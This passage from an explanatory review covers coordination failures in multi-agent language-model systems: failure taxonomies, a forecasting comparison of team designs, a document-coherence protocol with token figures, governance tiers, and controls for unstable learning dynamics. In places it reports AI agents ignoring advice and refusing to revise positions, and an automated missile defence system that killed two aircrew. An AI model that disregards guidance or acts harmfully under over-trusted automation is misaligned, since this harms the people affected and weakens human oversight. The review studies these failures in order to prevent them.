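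*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model, and shows how the shares of different failure types can change with a team's design. On SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, verification failures were common in every arrangement. There were also many failures between agents when the agent did not choose for itself when to consult the stronger model, mostly because it ignored the advice. Failures between agents were less prominent on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service tasks.

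Several kinds of misalignment can occur only if agents exchange messages, so a team that communicates more has more chances to fail in these ways, though it may still succeed more often overall. *Ask Your Advisor* classified only failed runs, so the share of failures in each category cannot alone show whether communication helped.

Small samples can also miss rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed traces into 26 detailed types. On average, a random sample of 50 traces contained about 21 types, and a sample of 500 contained nearly 25. Only the full set contained all 26. Poor information sharing and refusal to revise a position were among the rarest types.

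The broad categories were much easier to find, and samples of 50 traces contained all of them. But this shows only how few traces are needed to find every category on the researchers' existing list. It does not rule out other kinds of failure, such as problems that develop over weeks or depend on how thousands of agents interact.

There is also little research to compare these results with. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on the limitations of AI agents and found only two that focused mainly on coordination between agents. They observe that older theories of multi-agent systems had already described the same basic problems. But they think the problems now arise in a new way, because agents receive their roles in ordinary language and follow protocols that nobody has formally verified.

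### Comparing team designs on real events

A controlled experiment measures the effect of coordination better, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran one with forecasts of real events. They gave five team designs the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, instruction template and limit on the length of each reply. Each design estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The events had been decided after the model's training ended, and the agents could not search the web.

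Keeping the information equal matters because one design often gives agents more tools or longer transcripts than another. If the first design does better, the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from how the agents divide their work.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov measured the forecasts' calibration and resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. They have good resolution if they separate likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who always says 50% would be perfectly calibrated if half the events happened, but would have no resolution. Before the test, the researchers predicted how each design would affect calibration and resolution, and three of their five predictions were correct.

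Two designs offered the best combinations of accuracy and cost, but no difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The designs also used different total amounts of computing, which could explain part of any difference in accuracy. The study is more useful as a method than as evidence for a particular design, and the researchers present it that way. They have entered the same designs in a live forecasting contest, which should eventually provide more data.

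### Shared documents under one owner

When one organisation runs all the agents, it can choose how they share information. A simple method is to send every agent a full copy of each shared document at every step. With five agents, 50 steps and one document of 8,192 tokens, this uses 2,048,000 tokens, mostly to repeat unchanged text.

Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts a solution from computer chips, where several processors keep their own copies of the same data and need to know when a copy is out of date. These rules are called cache coherence. In the version that Parakhin recommends, two agents would share a plan as follows:

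1. Agents A and B both have version 7 of the plan.
2. A asks a central service for the exclusive right to edit it.
3. A finishes its edit and submits version 8. The service tells B that its copy is out of date.
4. B fetches the new version when it next needs the plan. If A has made three more edits by then, B still fetches the plan only once.

Parakhin tested the rules in a simulation with four agents, three documents of 4,096 tokens each, and 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten runs.

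| Share of actions that edit a document | Tokens with full copies | Tokens with coherence rules | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,980,000 | 98,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,980,000 | 152,000 | 92% |
| 25% | 1,980,000 | 231,000 | 88% |
| 50% | 1,979,000 | 312,000 | 84% |

Most of this saving comes from sending documents only when agents use them, rather than from the coherence rules. In the simulation, each agent acts at about three quarters of the steps and uses one document each time. That makes about 120 uses, whereas the full-copy method sends 480 copies. Fetching a fresh copy for every use would take about 492,000 tokens, 75% less than the full-copy method. Compared with fetching a copy for every use, the coherence rules save a further 80% when edits are rare, but only a little over a third when half of all actions are edits.

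The simulation counted tokens without running any language models, so it provides no evidence that agents do better work with these rules. It also assumed that agents pick documents at random. Parakhin considers the lack of data on real use the biggest gap between the simulation and practice.

Parakhin also used a program to check all of the roughly 2,400 states of a small model with three agents and one document. According to the paper, the check confirmed that two agents never edit the document at once, version numbers never go down, and no agent works from an outdated copy for more than a set number of steps.

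The specification printed in the paper does not support the third property. It sets the limit at three steps but lets an agent reread its copy any number of times, and the fifth reading in a row breaks the limit. The program may have checked a version with an additional restriction. The printed rules also mark other agents' copies as outdated when an edit begins, whereas the recommended rules wait until the edit is complete.

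The most practical finding is that a lease that is too short can make the central service discard a good edit. If an agent does not submit its edit in time, normally within 30 seconds, its lease expires and the service restores the last complete version. In Parakhin's tests on slow cloud machines, the language model sometimes took more than 20 seconds to reply, so shorter leases expired while it was still writing.

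The agent must then start again. If an edit takes 35 seconds and the lease lasts 30, the agent will never finish. Repeated attempts could also slow down the language model for everyone, which would make more leases expire. Parakhin does not report such a loop, but the loop would have the same structure as the failed lease renewals in the 2025 AWS outage. Parakhin has no formula for the right lease length because a language model's reply time is so hard to predict.

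Even an up-to-date document does not coordinate the agents' decisions. The 100 agents in the opening example all had the same accurate report and still crowded onto one server. Agents can also interpret the same text differently. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe how the meaning of a shared goal can drift over several messages without an obvious error in any single one.

### Agents with different owners

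Coherence rules depend on a central service that every agent obeys, which is harder to arrange when agents belong to different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some failures in MAST do not arise in this setting. For example, agents cannot lose a shared conversation history if each has always kept its own. The classification also includes failures with no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. Results from teams with one owner therefore do not transfer directly to teams with several.

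In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) organise the problem into three tiers, according to who has authority over the agents. The Gradient Institute prepared the framework for the Australian government in August 2026. The earlier failures did not involve language models, but they fit the tiers fairly well and show how the options narrow.

| Tier | Authority | Earlier example | Who could intervene |
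|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | The 2025 AWS outage | AWS could limit incoming work and switch off automatic failover |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | The book prices and the flash crash | Amazon could limit prices, and an exchange could halt trading |
| Open environment | No central authority | Internet routes stuck on a backup link | One network could disconnect its own link, but none could see the whole problem |

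A company can use the framework to identify a system's tier, the controls available in that tier, and the limits of its own authority. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can stop all of them. If its agents negotiate with repair companies' agents in a shared marketplace, the insurer can stop only its own and needs the marketplace to act on the others. On the open Internet, there may be nobody else to ask, so the framework includes the option of restricting what the company's own agents can do.

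Reid and colleagues based the framework on existing research and consultation with people in industry. They did not test it, and they describe their list of risks and controls as selective. They also leave out cases where a human participant breaks the agreed rules, which could be a serious problem in a marketplace of competitors. Some of the methods for overseeing agents depend on features of current language models that future models may not have.

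The book prices show a strength and a weakness of common rules. Amazon could have rejected any price more than 100 times the average for used copies, and neither seller would have had to change its program. But that rule would also have blocked a genuine rare edition priced that high, and someone would have had to think of the rule before the prices rose.

### Controls for unstable dynamics

Hammond and colleagues treat unstable dynamics as a separate source of risk because instability can affect agents whatever their goals. They point out that analysts usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no agent wants to change, and judge whether it is good. Agents that keep learning from one another may never reach one.

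Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in Itkin's simulations, is a simple example. Under modest conditions, a single agent using it is certain to find the best strategy. Several agents with partly conflicting goals can instead cycle through strategies, because each one's best strategy changes as the others learn. Hammond and colleagues also describe a study of automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The design is meant to ensure that bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them, yet the automated bidders could keep adjusting their bids without ever settling on that amount.

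Other theoretical work has found chaotic behaviour in groups of learning agents, and in some models it becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Small changes can also have abrupt effects. In one model, changing how often agents try something new altered the number of equilibria and which were stable. In 2025, however, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics among the most advanced AI systems. Most of the research on unstable dynamics uses small, abstract games and simple learning programs, so it shows what can happen but not how likely it is in practice.

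They suggest several controls that regulators could require in areas where safety is critical:

- The system pauses all interaction, or returns agents to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses a set threshold.
- Developers limit how much and how often agents can learn from new data, which lowers the gain.
- Developers coordinate or stagger updates to their models. Staggering would prevent many agents from changing their behaviour on the same day.
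- The system limits how many agents can interact, either directly or by charging more when it is busy.

Financial markets already use pauses, but Hammond and colleagues present the other measures mainly as ideas for AI agents and report no trials. If all agents resume at the same moment after a pause, they may act in sync, as routers can when they restart together after a power cut. Slower learning makes a group steadier but leaves it with outdated strategies for longer when conditions change.

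A pause also helps less if the people in charge trust the system too much. Hammond and colleagues describe how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.
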